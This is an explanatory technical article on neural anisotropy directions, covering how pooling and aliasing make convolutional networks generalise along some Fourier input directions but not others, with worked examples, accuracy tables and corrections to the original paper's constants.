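# Neural anisotropy directions: why convolutional networks learn some input directions and not others

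## Directions in image space and the Fourier basis

Neural anisotropy directions (NADs) are directions in the space of all images, ranked by how easily a given neural network architecture learns to separate two classes along each one. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced them in *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (2020) to explain why large convolutional networks fail on some two-class problems that logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, solves perfectly.

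Whether a network learns to separate two classes depends on the visual pattern that distinguishes them. It may learn one pattern well and fail to learn another of exactly the same strength.

### Images as points

A greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels is a list of 1,024 brightness values, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space of D = 1,024 dimensions. The difference between two images is also a list of 1,024 numbers, so it has the form of an image too. A direction v is such a list scaled to length one, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If every entry of v is 1/32, moving an image along v brightens the whole picture evenly. If the entries alternate between +1/32 and −1/32 like the squares of a chessboard, moving along v adds a fine checked texture.

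The projection of an image x on v is vᵀx = v₁x₁ + … + v_D x_D, which measures how much of the pattern v the image contains. For the even-brightness direction, it equals 32 times the mean pixel value. For the chessboard direction, it is close to zero on most photographs, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so they mostly cancel when added with alternating signs.

Two classes of images are linearly separable if some hyperplane divides them. For images with two pixels, a hyperplane is a line, and for images with 1,024 pixels, it is a flat surface of 1,023 dimensions. Suppose class A contains the two-pixel images (0.9, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.1), and class B contains (0.7, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.3). No threshold on either pixel alone separates the classes, and total brightness doesn't either, since each class has one image with a total of 1.6 and one with 0.4. But the projection on v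 = (1, −1)/√2 is about +0.14 for both images in A and −0.14 for both in B, so the line x₁ = x₂, which is perpendicular to v, separates A from B. The direction along which the classes differ, here v, is called the discriminative direction.

Logistic regression fits this kind of boundary. It learns one weight per pixel plus a constant, adds the constant to the sum of the weighted pixels, and predicts the class from the sign of the total.

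The datasets D(v) used to study NADs have two properties: their classes differ only along a chosen direction v, and every other direction contains random noise. In a blog post, LTS4, the EPFL laboratory behind the work, points out that simple linear transformations turn any of these datasets into any other. Rotating the whole space changes only v. Logistic regression has no preferred axes, so it does equally well on all of the datasets. If a network's accuracy varies with v, the cause must be in the network.

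### What the layers do

A neural network passes the pixel values through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones using weights that are adjusted during training. The arrangement of the layers is called the architecture. In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, usually followed by a simple nonlinear step such as replacing negative values with zero. The structure of such a layer doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. If we shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way and shuffle the weights to match, the layer computes the same outputs.

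A convolutional layer is designed to combine neighbouring pixels. It slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel (say 3 × 3), across the image. At each position, it multiplies the nine pixels under the kernel by the nine weights and adds up the results. The weights are the same at every position, and the sums form a new grid called the feature map. The stride is the distance the kernel moves between positions. A stride of 1 visits every pixel, while a stride of 2 skips every other one and so halves the width and height of the map. A 3 × 3 kernel fits in only 30 × 30 positions inside a 32 × 32 image, so designers often add padding, a ring of extra pixels (usually zeros) around the image, to keep the map at 32 × 32.

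Pooling shrinks the map by replacing each neighbourhood, for example each 2 × 2 block, with its average or its largest value. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues treat average pooling as smoothing followed by subsampling, which keeps one value out of every few. Subsampling can make waves of different frequencies indistinguishable, an effect called aliasing. A typical convolutional network (CNN) stacks many convolutions with some pooling in between and ends in a fully connected layer. For a two-class problem, the output is a single score f(x), and its sign gives the class.

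Many different functions fit any finite training set, and a large network can fit the examples using accidental patterns in the noise that will not recur in new images. Which function the network learns depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into the learning method. For example, a convolutional layer shares its kernel weights across positions, so it processes a shape the same way wherever it appears. A directional inductive bias is a tendency to pick, from all the functions that fit, one that separates the data along certain input directions.

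The directional bias also affects curved boundaries. In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) placed two classes on concentric circles in a plane inside a high-dimensional space. Fully connected networks learned the circular boundary whatever the plane's orientation. ResNet-18, a much larger CNN, seldom learned it when the plane was chosen at random.

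### The input gradient

To find out which direction a network relies on, one can ask how its score responds to small changes in the image. The input gradient ∇f(x) lists the slope of the score with respect to each pixel, so it has 1,024 entries and is image-shaped. For a small change δ,

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ δᵀ∇f(x).

Movahedi and colleagues draw the standard conclusion that, of all changes of a given small length, the one along the gradient alters the score most and may flip the prediction.

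In the two-pixel example, the function f(x) = x₁ − x₂ has gradient (1, −1) everywhere. The image (0.9, 0.7) has a score of 0.2. A step of length 0.15 against the gradient lowers the score by 0.15 × √2 ≈ 0.21, which changes the predicted class. A step of the same length along (1, 1)/√2 brightens both pixels equally and does not change the score. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to alter the prediction.

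The gradient also gives the orientation of the decision boundary. If the gradient points along v at most data points, the boundary there runs perpendicular to v, which is necessary for generalising on D(v).

### Building the Fourier basis

Nobody can test every direction in 1,024 dimensions, but it is practical to test the directions in an orthonormal basis, a set of D mutually perpendicular unit vectors whose weighted sums can produce any image. Single pixels form one such basis. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues mostly used another, made of waves, reasoning that it represents the features of standard vision datasets well.

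Start with a single row of D pixels, x[0] to x[D−1]. The discrete Fourier transform assigns to each whole number k, the frequency, the coefficient

x̂[k] = (1/√D) Σₙ x[n] e^(−2πikn/D).

Since e^(−iθ) = cos θ − i sin θ, the real part of the coefficient measures the row's overlap with a cosine that completes k cycles across it, and the imaginary part measures the overlap with a sine of the same frequency, with the sign reversed. The D coefficients contain 2D real numbers, but the row has only D values, so half of those numbers must be redundant. Replacing k by D − k turns e^(−2πikn/D) into e^(+2πikn/D), and because the pixels are real numbers, x̂[D−k] is the complex conjugate of x̂[k]. Together, the two coefficients therefore give two independent real numbers, one for a cosine vector and one for a sine vector of the same frequency.

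The table lists the whole basis for D = 4. Its last column gives the projection of the row x = (5, 2, 1, 0) onto each vector.

| Frequency | Basis vector | Projection of (5, 2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, cosine | (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | 4 |
| 1, cosine | (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 | 2√2 |
| 1, sine | (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2 | √2 |
| 2, cosine | (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 | 2 |

Multiplying each vector by its projection gives (2, 2, 2, 2), (2, 0, −2, 0), (0, 1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), which add up to the original row. The row's complex coefficients are 4, 2 − i, 2 and 2 + i. The second and fourth are conjugates, as they should be.

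There are three cosines here and only one sine. At frequency 0 the sine is zero everywhere, and at frequency D/2 it completes half a cycle per pixel, so every sample falls on a zero crossing. (The general formula in the appendix of *Neural Anisotropy Directions* lists a sine at D/2 as well. For even D that vector is zero, and the cosines at 0 and D/2 need rescaling to unit length.)

In an image, each frequency has two components, k₁ down the picture and k₂ across it. The cosine vector has entries proportional to cos(2π(k₁m + k₂n)/32) at row m and column n, and appears as parallel stripes. The frequency (0, 1) gives a broad dark band down the middle of the picture, with a light band on either side. Equal values of k₁ and k₂ give diagonal stripes, and (16, 16) gives the chessboard. The redundant partner of (k₁, k₂) is now (−k₁, −k₂), counted modulo 32. The frequencies (0, 0), (0, 16), (16,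 0) and (16, 16) are their own partners and give one direction each. The other 1,020 form 510 pairs, each with a cosine and a sine, for a total of 4 + 510 + 510 = 1,024 directions.

Plots of results over this basis look like small square images, but each point stands for a frequency, not a position in an image. The frequency (0, 0) is usually at the centre. Points farther from the centre stand for finer stripes, the angle gives the stripes' orientation, and the corners hold the finest diagonal patterns. Points opposite each other across the centre belong to the same wave, so the plot looks the same after a half turn. The colour shows the measured quantity, such as the test accuracy of a network trained on D(v) with that wave as v. In a plot for the sine vectors, the four self-paired frequencies appear as gaps.

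In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) averaged the Fourier amplitudes of the validation images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The amplitudes were concentrated around the centre of the spectrum, where low frequencies are plotted. So photographs generally contain a lot of low-frequency content and little high-frequency content.

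### Image frequency and function frequency

So far, "frequency" has described a pattern in an image. A better-known body of research uses the word for a property of the function that a network computes. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer fully connected network to fit a function of a single number between 0 and 1. The function was a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the lower-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. This tendency of training to produce functions that vary slowly with their input before functions that vary quickly is called spectral bias.

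*Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes image frequency, the rate at which brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, from response frequency, the rate at which the output changes as pixel values change. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, which have 28 × 28 pixels, image frequency has two coordinates and response frequency has 784. *Overview frequency principle/spectral bias in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Luo, 2022), a survey, warns that the two are easy to confuse in image classification.

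The chessboard direction shows the difference between the frequency of an image pattern and the frequency of a function. If v is the chessboard, it has the highest image frequency that the pixel grid allows, but the function f(x) = vᵀx is linear, so its output rises at a constant rate as more of the chessboard is added to the image. This function is as simple as the one that measures overall brightness. The opposite case is sin(20 vᵀx) with v the even-brightness direction. Here v has zero image frequency, but the output oscillates as the image gets brighter. Spectral bias therefore does not explain why a network would succeed on D(v) for one v and fail for another, because the separating function is equally simple for every v.

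(Spectral bias has its own exceptions. Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, studied models that train only the coefficients of fixed functions. They proved sufficient conditions for the lower of two frequencies to come first, and note that this does not always happen.)

An experiment can vary the two frequencies independently. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) added noise to the CIFAR-10 training labels. The noise followed a sine wave in each image's projection onto a chosen direction V, so the speed of the sine set the function frequency and V set the image frequency. When they held the speed fixed, networks learned the noise most readily if V was a wave of low but nonzero image frequency. They could not explain this result. The noise might be easier to learn along those directions because photographs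 vary more along them, or the convolutional architecture might favour them whatever the data. D(v) helps separate these explanations because its noise has the same strength in every direction other than v and the statistics of photographs play no part.

In this literature, "direction" can also mean the direction of a network's weight vector. When a network classifies its training data perfectly, further training with the usual losses makes the weights grow without limit. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved for a broad class of networks that the weights divided by their overall length still converge. The direction they converge to lies in the space of weights, which has one coordinate per weight, and does not by itself identify any pattern in an image.

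In one special case, a network's weights do define a direction in image space. The weights of a fully connected network without nonlinear steps multiply out to a single vector with one entry per pixel. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, showed that with the logistic loss and linearly separable data, gradient descent turns this vector toward the maximum-margin direction, the one whose hyperplane leaves the widest gap to the nearest training points. The data alone determine that direction, so rotating all the training images in image space rotates it too, whereas the directions that a CNN favours stay fixed.

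## Training networks on data separable along one Fourier direction

The central experiment of *Neural Anisotropy Directions* trains the same few architectures over and over, changing only the pattern that distinguishes the two classes. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues generated every image from the formula

x = εyv + w.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, v is the discriminative direction, and ε sets the strength of the signal. The noise w is Gaussian with covariance σ²(I − vvᵀ), where I is the identity matrix, so its standard deviation is σ along every direction perpendicular to v and zero along v. D(v) is the resulting distribution of images and labels.

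Because the noise has no component along v, the projection vᵀx equals εy. With ε = 1, every image of one class projects to +1 and every image of the other to −1. The hyperplane vᵀx = 0 therefore classifies all images correctly, including those outside the training set.

The signal is tiny compared with the noise in the other directions. The main experiment used ε = 1 and σ = 3, so the signal has length 1, while the noise has 1,023 independent components of scale 3 and a total length of about 3√1023 ≈ 96. If v is the chessboard, the signal changes each pixel by 1/32 ≈ 0.03 and the noise changes it by about 3, so both classes would look like static to a person.

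Success on D(v) depends on finding v, the one direction without noise, and a linear model can still do this. The crudest method is to multiply each of 10,000 training images by its label and average the results. This gives v plus noise of length 96/√10,000 ≈ 0.96, which classifies new images with only about 64% accuracy. Least squares can instead use the fact that vᵀx = y holds exactly for every training image. The training set then provides 10,000 equations in 1,024 unknowns, and a little over a thousand images are enough to determine v completely.

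### The design

All images were 32 × 32 and greyscale. For each direction, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues drew 10,000 training images and 10,000 test images and trained a network for 20 epochs, or passes through the training set. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each batch of images. With batches of 128, each network received roughly 1,600 adjustments. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment, had a maximum of 0.5 and decayed linearly. The loss was cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification, and they added no explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

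The experiments compared logistic regression with four convolutional networks. LeNet is a small network from the 1990s, designed for reading documents. VGG is a plain stack of convolutions and pooling layers. ResNet-18 has 18 layers, with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers. DenseNet-121 has 121 layers, and within each block every layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers. The last three come from families that did well on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

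The directions were the 514 cosine vectors of the two-dimensional Fourier basis. A full accuracy map for one architecture therefore summarises 514 separate classification problems, all equally hard for a method with no preferred directions.

### The accuracy maps

Logistic regression reaches near-perfect test accuracy at every frequency. The convolutional networks do well in some regions of the frequency plane and badly in others. DenseNet-121, the deepest network in the comparison, generalises on only a few of the distributions.

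The regions also differ from one network to another, and accuracy in these maps does not fall steadily from low to high frequencies. Because two architectures may succeed on quite different sets of waves, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the set of learnable distributions as a signature of the architecture.

VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 reached nearly 100% accuracy on their 10,000 training images, even for directions where they failed on the test images. Optimisation had not stalled in those cases, but the functions the networks learned generalised poorly. LeNet did not reach nearly 100% in training, so some of its errors may come from underfitting.

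Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues repeated the experiment with the sine vectors. A sine has the same frequency as its cosine partner and differs only in where its stripes fall. The results were similar, so the bias is not specific to one position of the stripes.

### Less noise

The table shows the effect of changing the noise while ε stays at 1. Logistic regression classified the test images perfectly at all three noise levels in the accuracy experiments (σ = 0, 1 and 3).

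| σ | Typical noise length | Convolutional networks on the Fourier directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | LeNet fails on a few directions; the others generalise |
| 0.5 | 16 | Some directions take much longer to train than others |
| 1 | 32 | Accuracy drops in some directions, slightly less for ResNet-18 |
| 3 | 96 | Accuracy depends strongly on direction for all four |

Without noise (σ = 0), the dataset contains only two different images, v and −v, repeated thousands of times, and the test set contains the same two. A network can't overfit here because it has already trained on every image in the test set. When LeNet fails at a few frequencies, it can't fit even the training data, which only requires telling a faint wave from its negative. Either its layers lose the signal or SGD can't make use of it in the time available.

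The larger networks do not have this trouble at σ = 0, so the signal gets through their layers at every frequency. They fail only when the images also contain noise that they can fit instead, as at σ = 3.

At σ = 0.5, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues counted the training iterations that the networks needed to reach a small training loss. The count depended heavily on the direction, even though the noise was mild, so the networks' preference for some directions also shows up as a difference in training speed. This difference could explain the failures at σ = 3. A network that is slow to use v and quick to use patterns in the noise may fit the training set with the noise before it has made much use of v. The loss is then close to zero, which leaves little gradient to correct the solution. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it, since nobody tracked which patterns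 the networks were using at each stage.

### Why random directions all look the same

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call their choice of the Fourier basis "almost arbitrary". They also ran the experiment with a random orthonormal basis instead, keeping ε = 1 and σ = 3, and the differences between directions nearly disappeared. In the plots in the paper's *Supplementary material* (2020), LeNet's accuracy lies between about 58% and 63% on some 250 random directions, and ResNet-18's between about 52% and 56%. Each test set has only 10,000 images, so even a network with exactly the same true accuracy on 250 datasets would show a spread of nearly 3 percentage points. Most of the visible variation could therefore be sampling error.

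The networks do poorly on all of these random directions because each one mixes nearly all the Fourier directions. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the networks have no directional preference.

Suppose a network could use only 100 of the 1,024 Fourier directions. If v is one of the 100, the network can compute vᵀx exactly and classify perfectly. If v is one of the other 924, the usable directions contain no information about the label, and the network can do no better than chance. If v is a random direction, its squared projections on the 1,024 Fourier directions add up to 1, so the 100 usable ones contain about 9.8% of the total. This share varies little between random vectors, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so the network would perform about equally well on almost every random direction.

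It is also a bad position, because a share of 9.8% leaves a signal of length √0.098 ≈ 0.31. The noise is now present too, since it vanishes only along the whole of v and the network has access to only part of v. Along that part, the noise has a scale of 3 × √0.902 ≈ 2.85. The best achievable accuracy is the share of a standard normal distribution below 0.31/2.85 ≈ 0.11, which is about 54%.

This is close to what ResNet-18 achieved, but I should not be read as an estimate that ResNet-18 uses 100 directions.

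The figure of 100 is invented, and the preferences of real architectures have no sharp cutoff. The calculation still explains why testing random directions is an ineffective way to find an architecture's preferred directions. Seeing a difference requires testing directions that lie mostly inside or mostly outside the preferred set, and the Fourier basis happens to contain many of both.

### A fully connected network

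Logistic regression is a linear model, so its success does not rule out that all large nonlinear networks would overfit on D(v). Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore trained a fully connected network, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), with three hidden layers of 500 units each. At ε = 1 and σ = 3, it generalised perfectly on every direction they tested.

Those directions were the MLP's own estimated NADs, an orthonormal basis computed from the untrained network, rather than Fourier waves. The choice of basis hardly matters for an MLP because of a symmetry. Rotating all the images by a matrix R turns D(v) into D(Rv). If we also rotate the first layer's weights to match, the network computes the same outputs, and it continues to do so after every SGD step. When the initial weights come from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in all directions, the rotated weights are just as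 likely as the original ones. The network is then equally likely to succeed for every v, so results on any basis also apply to the Fourier waves.

A convolutional network lacks this symmetry because a general rotation of image space mixes pixels from across the whole image, and no choice of kernel weights can undo that mixing.

The MLP has about a million weights and can fit noise, so its success rules out the explanation that large nonlinear networks trained with SGD always overfit on this problem.

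### More training data

To test how the failures depend on the amount of data, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained LeNet and ResNet-18 on sets of different sizes, again with ε = 1 and σ = 3 and with each network's NADs as the directions. The sizes in the *Supplementary material* range from 100 to 100,000 images. Both networks needed fewer images to generalise when v was a direction they favoured. With enough images, ResNet-18 generalised perfectly on every direction tested, including those it favoured least.

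So ResNet-18 can represent the right boundary for these directions, and SGD can find it. The architecture changes how many examples are needed. A linear model can determine v from about a thousand images, but ResNet-18 may need more than ten times as many for an unfavourable direction.

The paper explains the effect of the extra images by noting that they make it harder to fit the labels using noise. But if the schedule stayed at 20 epochs, the network also received ten times as many weight updates with 100,000 images as with 10,000, which may also have contributed. Training for longer on the smaller set would separate the two effects.

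Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not tune the training settings. They kept the first configuration that revealed the bias, and they say that their observations concern relative differences between directions, not exact accuracies. The comparison between directions is still fair because every direction had the same settings, but the maps do not show the best accuracy each architecture could reach. With a lower learning rate or a penalty on large weights, the networks might learn some of the directions they failed to learn from 10,000 images. The group published its code, which can be used to try other settings.

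### What the networks had fitted

A network with nearly perfect training accuracy but poor test accuracy has fitted something other than v. The images contain only v and noise, so it must have fitted the noise, which is independent of the labels.

Suppose first that the boundary were a hyperplane and made no use of v. It would have to separate 10,000 random points in the 1,023 dimensions of the noise, with labels that might as well come from coin tosses. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many of the 2ᴺ possible labellings of N points a hyperplane can separate. For points in general position in d dimensions, the number is

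2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Dividing by 2ᴺ gives the probability that a random labelling is separable, and this equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

Here d = 1,023. With up to 1,024 points, the probability is 1, so a hyperplane can fit any labels. With 2,048 points, it is exactly one half. With 10,000 points, it is the probability of getting at most 1,023 heads in 9,999 tosses, when the expected number is about 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50. That probability is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, so practically no hyperplane can fit the training set from the noise alone.

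A hyperplane might still use v just enough to fit the training images and rely on noise for the rest. Its weight vector can be written as av + bu, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to v. On a new image, the first part contributes ±a and the second contributes noise of scale 3b, so the accuracy depends on the ratio s = a/(3b). (Adding a constant term does not help.) Gordon's inequality, a standard tool for random Gaussian matrices, limits how small s can be. For 10,000 images and 1,023 noise dimensions, a hyperplane that fits every training image almost certainly has s of at least 0.86, so its test accuracy is at least about 80%. If it may misclassify one training image in a hundred, the lower limit on accuracy drops to about 75%.

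A network that fits its training images almost perfectly but scores well below these limits on new ones must therefore have a curved boundary. ResNet-18 scored 52% to 56% on random directions, far below the limits. If it fitted its training sets there as closely as it did in the Fourier experiment, its boundary was not close to a hyperplane, even though a hyperplane would have classified every image correctly.

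The argument works only for the runs with 10,000 images. With 100 or 1,000 images, a hyperplane can fit the labels from the noise alone, so we can't infer anything about the shape of the boundary from poor test accuracy.

Memorisation means fitting the training labels in a way that does not carry over to new examples. The geometry of D(v) makes memorisation easy for a flexible function. Two noise vectors of length 96 in 1,023 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so any two images are about 136 apart. The function can therefore change its output near one training image to give the right label without affecting its output at the others. But a new image is also about 136 away from every training image, and the nearest one is barely more likely to share its label than to have the opposite one. This is because the squared distance between two images is only 4 larger on average when their classes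 differ, while its random variation is about 800.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues contrast this with an earlier finding that networks memorise datasets with random labels, which contain no pattern to learn. The classes in D(v) are perfectly separable along v, but networks may still memorise the training data. The researchers attribute this to the directional inductive bias. Of the functions that fit the training data, the network learns one aligned with the directions this bias favours. If v is among those directions, the network generalises. Otherwise, it fits the noise in those directions. The accuracy maps are consistent with this explanation, though they do not show which noise patterns a failing network has used.

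LeNet did not reach full training accuracy, which leaves a gap in the evidence for memorisation. A later test by Movahedi and colleagues helps to fill it. They relabelled the CIFAR-10 photographs according to which side of a chosen hyperplane each one fell on, and set the learning rate and number of epochs so that every model, including LeNet, reached 100% training accuracy. Test accuracy still fell when the architecture was biased against the hyperplane's direction. They too conclude that the models memorise the training images through features in other directions. However, photographs vary much more along some directions than others, and the test ranked directions by a combination of this variation and the architecture's bias, so the evidence from D(v) better isolates the effect of the architecture.

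The number of weights can't explain the pattern either, because it is the same for every v. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed all the pooling layers, which if anything increased the networks' capacity, the accuracies evened out across frequencies.

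## How pooling favours some frequencies over others

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the pooling layers, adjusted the fully connected layers to fit the larger feature maps, and trained the networks again on the Fourier directions. Test accuracy improved. It also evened out in two networks, which one of the paper's conference reviewers identified as LeNet and ResNet-18.

Removing pooling can greatly increase a network's capacity. In the classic LeNet design, two rounds of convolution and pooling turn a 32 × 32 image into 16 maps of 5 × 5, so the first fully connected layer has 400 inputs. Without pooling, the maps are 24 × 24 and the layer has 9,216 inputs. If the layer has 120 units, this increases its number of weights from 48,000 to about 1.1 million.

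It is unclear whether the experiment removed the convolutions with a stride of 2, which do most of the downsampling in ResNet-18. The paper's description of the change mentions only pooling and fully connected layers. If the strides stayed, the network still subsampled its feature maps, and the improvement must come from removing the averaging. If they were also removed, the result concerns every way of lowering the resolution. The README for the code that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues published doesn't list the pooling ablation. The reviewer asked a related question, whether a network that downsamples only by striding would also be free of the bias.

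The other uncertainty is that part of the improvement may come from the enlarged layer rather than from removing pooling. This layer has a separate weight for each position in the feature map, which makes the modified network more like an MLP, and the MLP generalised in every direction. Pooling is still the obvious candidate, and its effect on a wave is simple enough to work out exactly.

### The spectrum after pooling

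Average pooling replaces each block of S neighbours in a row of D pixels with its average, which leaves M = D/S values. This is the same as computing a running average at every position and keeping every S-th result.

The running average is the prefilter. If the row is a pure wave of frequency k, the running average is the same wave, multiplied by a constant m[k], the gain. For pairs of pixels,

m[k] = (1 + e^(2πik/D))/2, and so |m[k]| = |cos(πk/D)|.

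Pooling leaves the lowest frequencies almost unchanged. It completely removes the frequency k = D/2, because at that frequency the row alternates between +1 and −1 and each pair averages to zero.

Subsampling then causes aliasing. The waves of frequency k and k + M differ at position n by the factor e^(2πin/S), which equals 1 whenever n is a multiple of S. Those are the positions that subsampling keeps, so the two waves become identical. Each coefficient of the pooled row is therefore a sum over S input frequencies:

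ẑ[t] = (1/√S) × (m[t] x̂[t] + m[t+M] x̂[t+M] + … + m[t+(S−1)M] x̂[t+(S−1)M]).

Averaging adjacent pairs of pixels reduces both (5, 2, 1, 0) and (4, 3, 0, 1) to (3.5, 0.5). The two rows differ by the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). If the class depended on that pattern, no later layer could recover it.

Most frequencies are not erased like this. They get weaker, and other frequencies land on top of them.

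### When noise hides the signal

In D(v), every direction except v contains noise, so aliasing adds noise to the signal. Theorem 1 of *Neural Anisotropy Directions* gives the best test accuracy that any classifier can reach if it sees only the pooled row, when v is the wave of frequency ℓ:

1 − Q((√2 ε/2σ) γ(ℓ)), with γ²(ℓ) = S |m[ℓ]|² / (|m[ℓ+M]|² + … + |m[ℓ+(S−1)M]|²).

Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, and frequencies wrap around at D. Apart from constants, γ²(ℓ) is a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared gain of the signal's frequency divided by the squared gains of the frequencies that alias onto it.

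The proof relies on the label affecting only one pooled coefficient, the one at ℓ modulo M, and its redundant conjugate. The other coefficients contain noise that is independent of the label, so a classifier can ignore them. The remaining coefficient is a complex number, and the signal moves it along a line in the complex plane, in opposite directions for the two classes. Noise from the sine wave of the same frequency moves it at right angles to that line, so it does not affect the classification. Noise from the S − 1 aliased frequencies has a component along the line. Positions along the line therefore follow a normal distribution for each class, with the same spread and opposite means. The best classifier uses the sign of the position, and its error is the probability in the tail on the wrong side of zero.

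For pairs of pixels (S = 2) there is only one aliased frequency, and its gain is sin(πℓ/D). The best accuracy is then Φ((ε/σ) cot(πℓ/D)), where Φ = 1 − Q. With D = 128 and ε = σ = 1, three frequencies give:

| Frequency ℓ | Gain of the signal | Gain of the aliased noise | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| 48 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 60 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.54 |

Frequencies 16 and 48 alias onto each other, so their gains swap. At ℓ = 60, the noise comes from frequency 4, which the prefilter barely attenuates.

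The theorem's constants need some care, though correcting them does not change which frequencies pooling favours. In the supplement, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues restate the theorem without the factor √2, although their proof ends with it. For pairs, the version without √2 would give 0.96 instead of 0.99 at ℓ = 16. The factor S is also doubtful, because the proof applies the 1/√S of the aliasing formula to the noise but not to the signal. If ℓ and −ℓ do not alias onto each other, a direct calculation with the real cosine wave gives Φ((ε/σ) |m[ℓ]| / √N), where N is the sum of squared gains in the denominator of γ². For pairs, this agrees with the version with √2, so the table's values do not change. For blocks of four, the theorem's argument to Φ is too large by a factor of √2.

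With larger blocks, accuracy also doesn't always fall as frequency rises. With S = 4 and D = 128, the gain falls to zero at ℓ = 32, climbs back to 0.27 at ℓ = 46, and returns to zero at ℓ = 64. With the corrected constant, the best accuracy is about 0.91 at ℓ = 12, 0.50 at ℓ = 32 and 0.61 at ℓ = 46. So even one pooling layer can produce an accuracy map with separate peaks. In a two-dimensional image, the gain of a 2 × 2 block is the product of a row factor and a column factor, and the finest diagonal patterns, at the corners of the frequency plane, are weakened most.

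All this assumes that pooling acts on the raw pixels. In a real network a convolution comes first, and it can remove the noise before aliasing happens. The three-weight kernel (1, a, 1) multiplies a wave of frequency k by a + 2cos(2πk/D). For the signal at ℓ = 60, the noise to remove is at frequency 4. Setting a = −2cos(8π/128) ≈ −1.96 cancels frequency 4 and multiplies frequency 60 by about −3.9. The signal then survives pooling with no noise aliased onto it, so a classifier can be right every time.

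The network therefore only has to learn one small kernel for the worst frequency in the table to go from nearly unsolvable to perfectly solvable.

### Slow learning without any loss

To study whether it will, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used a model simple enough to analyse:

f(x) = θᵀA(m ⊙ φ ⊙ x).

Here x is a list of frequency coefficients, treated as real numbers, and ⊙ multiplies lists entry by entry. The trainable list φ represents a stack of convolutions, which can set any gain at each frequency. The fixed list m is the pooling prefilter, the matrix A represents aliasing, and the trainable list θ is the final layer. The noise now has scale σ at every frequency, including ℓ.

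No information has to be lost in this model. Setting φ[ℓ] = 1/m[ℓ] and every other entry of φ to zero removes the aliased noise and restores the signal to full strength. The best accuracy is Φ(ε/σ) for every ℓ with a nonzero gain, so any difference between these frequencies must come from training.

Lemma 1 describes the curvature of the squared loss (y − f(x))² as φ varies, averaged over the data and over random weights. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends when one weight changes. The output depends on φ[t] through the product θ·m[t]·x[t], so the curvature for φ[t] is proportional to m²[t] times the average of x²[t]. That average is σ² for a pure noise frequency and ε² + σ² for the signal's frequency. In the lemma's notation, the matrix of curvatures is

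2ε² m²[ℓ] σ_θ² diag(e_ℓ) + 2σ² σ_θ² diag(m²),

where σ_θ is the scale of the random entries of θ and diag(e_ℓ) has a single 1, at position ℓ. The first term comes from the signal and the second from the noise. (The aliasing matrix also contributes a factor of 1/S, which the lemma omits. It cancels in the ratio below.)

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compare the signal's curvature with the largest curvature due to noise:

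ζ(ℓ) = ε² m²[ℓ] / (σ² max m²).

When this ratio is small, gradient descent has no single learning rate that suits every weight. Suppose the loss along some weight is a parabola with curvature h. One step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηh. If η exceeds 2/h, the error grows at each step, so the weight with the highest curvature limits the learning rate for all of them. At that learning rate, each step removes only a small fraction of the error in a weight with much lower curvature.

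The table uses pairs of pixels, D = 128, ε = 1 and σ = 0.5. The last column gives the number of steps needed to bring the error in φ[ℓ] below 1% of its starting value, assuming that the loss is a fixed quadratic with the curvatures above and that η is one over the largest curvature.

| Frequency ℓ | m²[ℓ] | ζ(ℓ) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.85 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 48 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 4 |
| 60 | 0.0096 | 0.04 | 94 |

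Real training is slower than this in every case, because θ changes along with φ, which changes the bowl's shape. SGD also estimates the gradient from a small batch, and the estimate fluctuates most along the high-gain noise frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute the slow convergence at low ζ to these fluctuations.

ζ is better read as a ranking than as a threshold. In the main accuracy experiment σ was 3, so ζ could not exceed 1/9 at any frequency, yet the convolutional networks generalised at some of them.

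The squared gains m²[ℓ] also give this model's preferred directions when computed from its input-gradient covariance, without any training.

### Pooling in kernel theory

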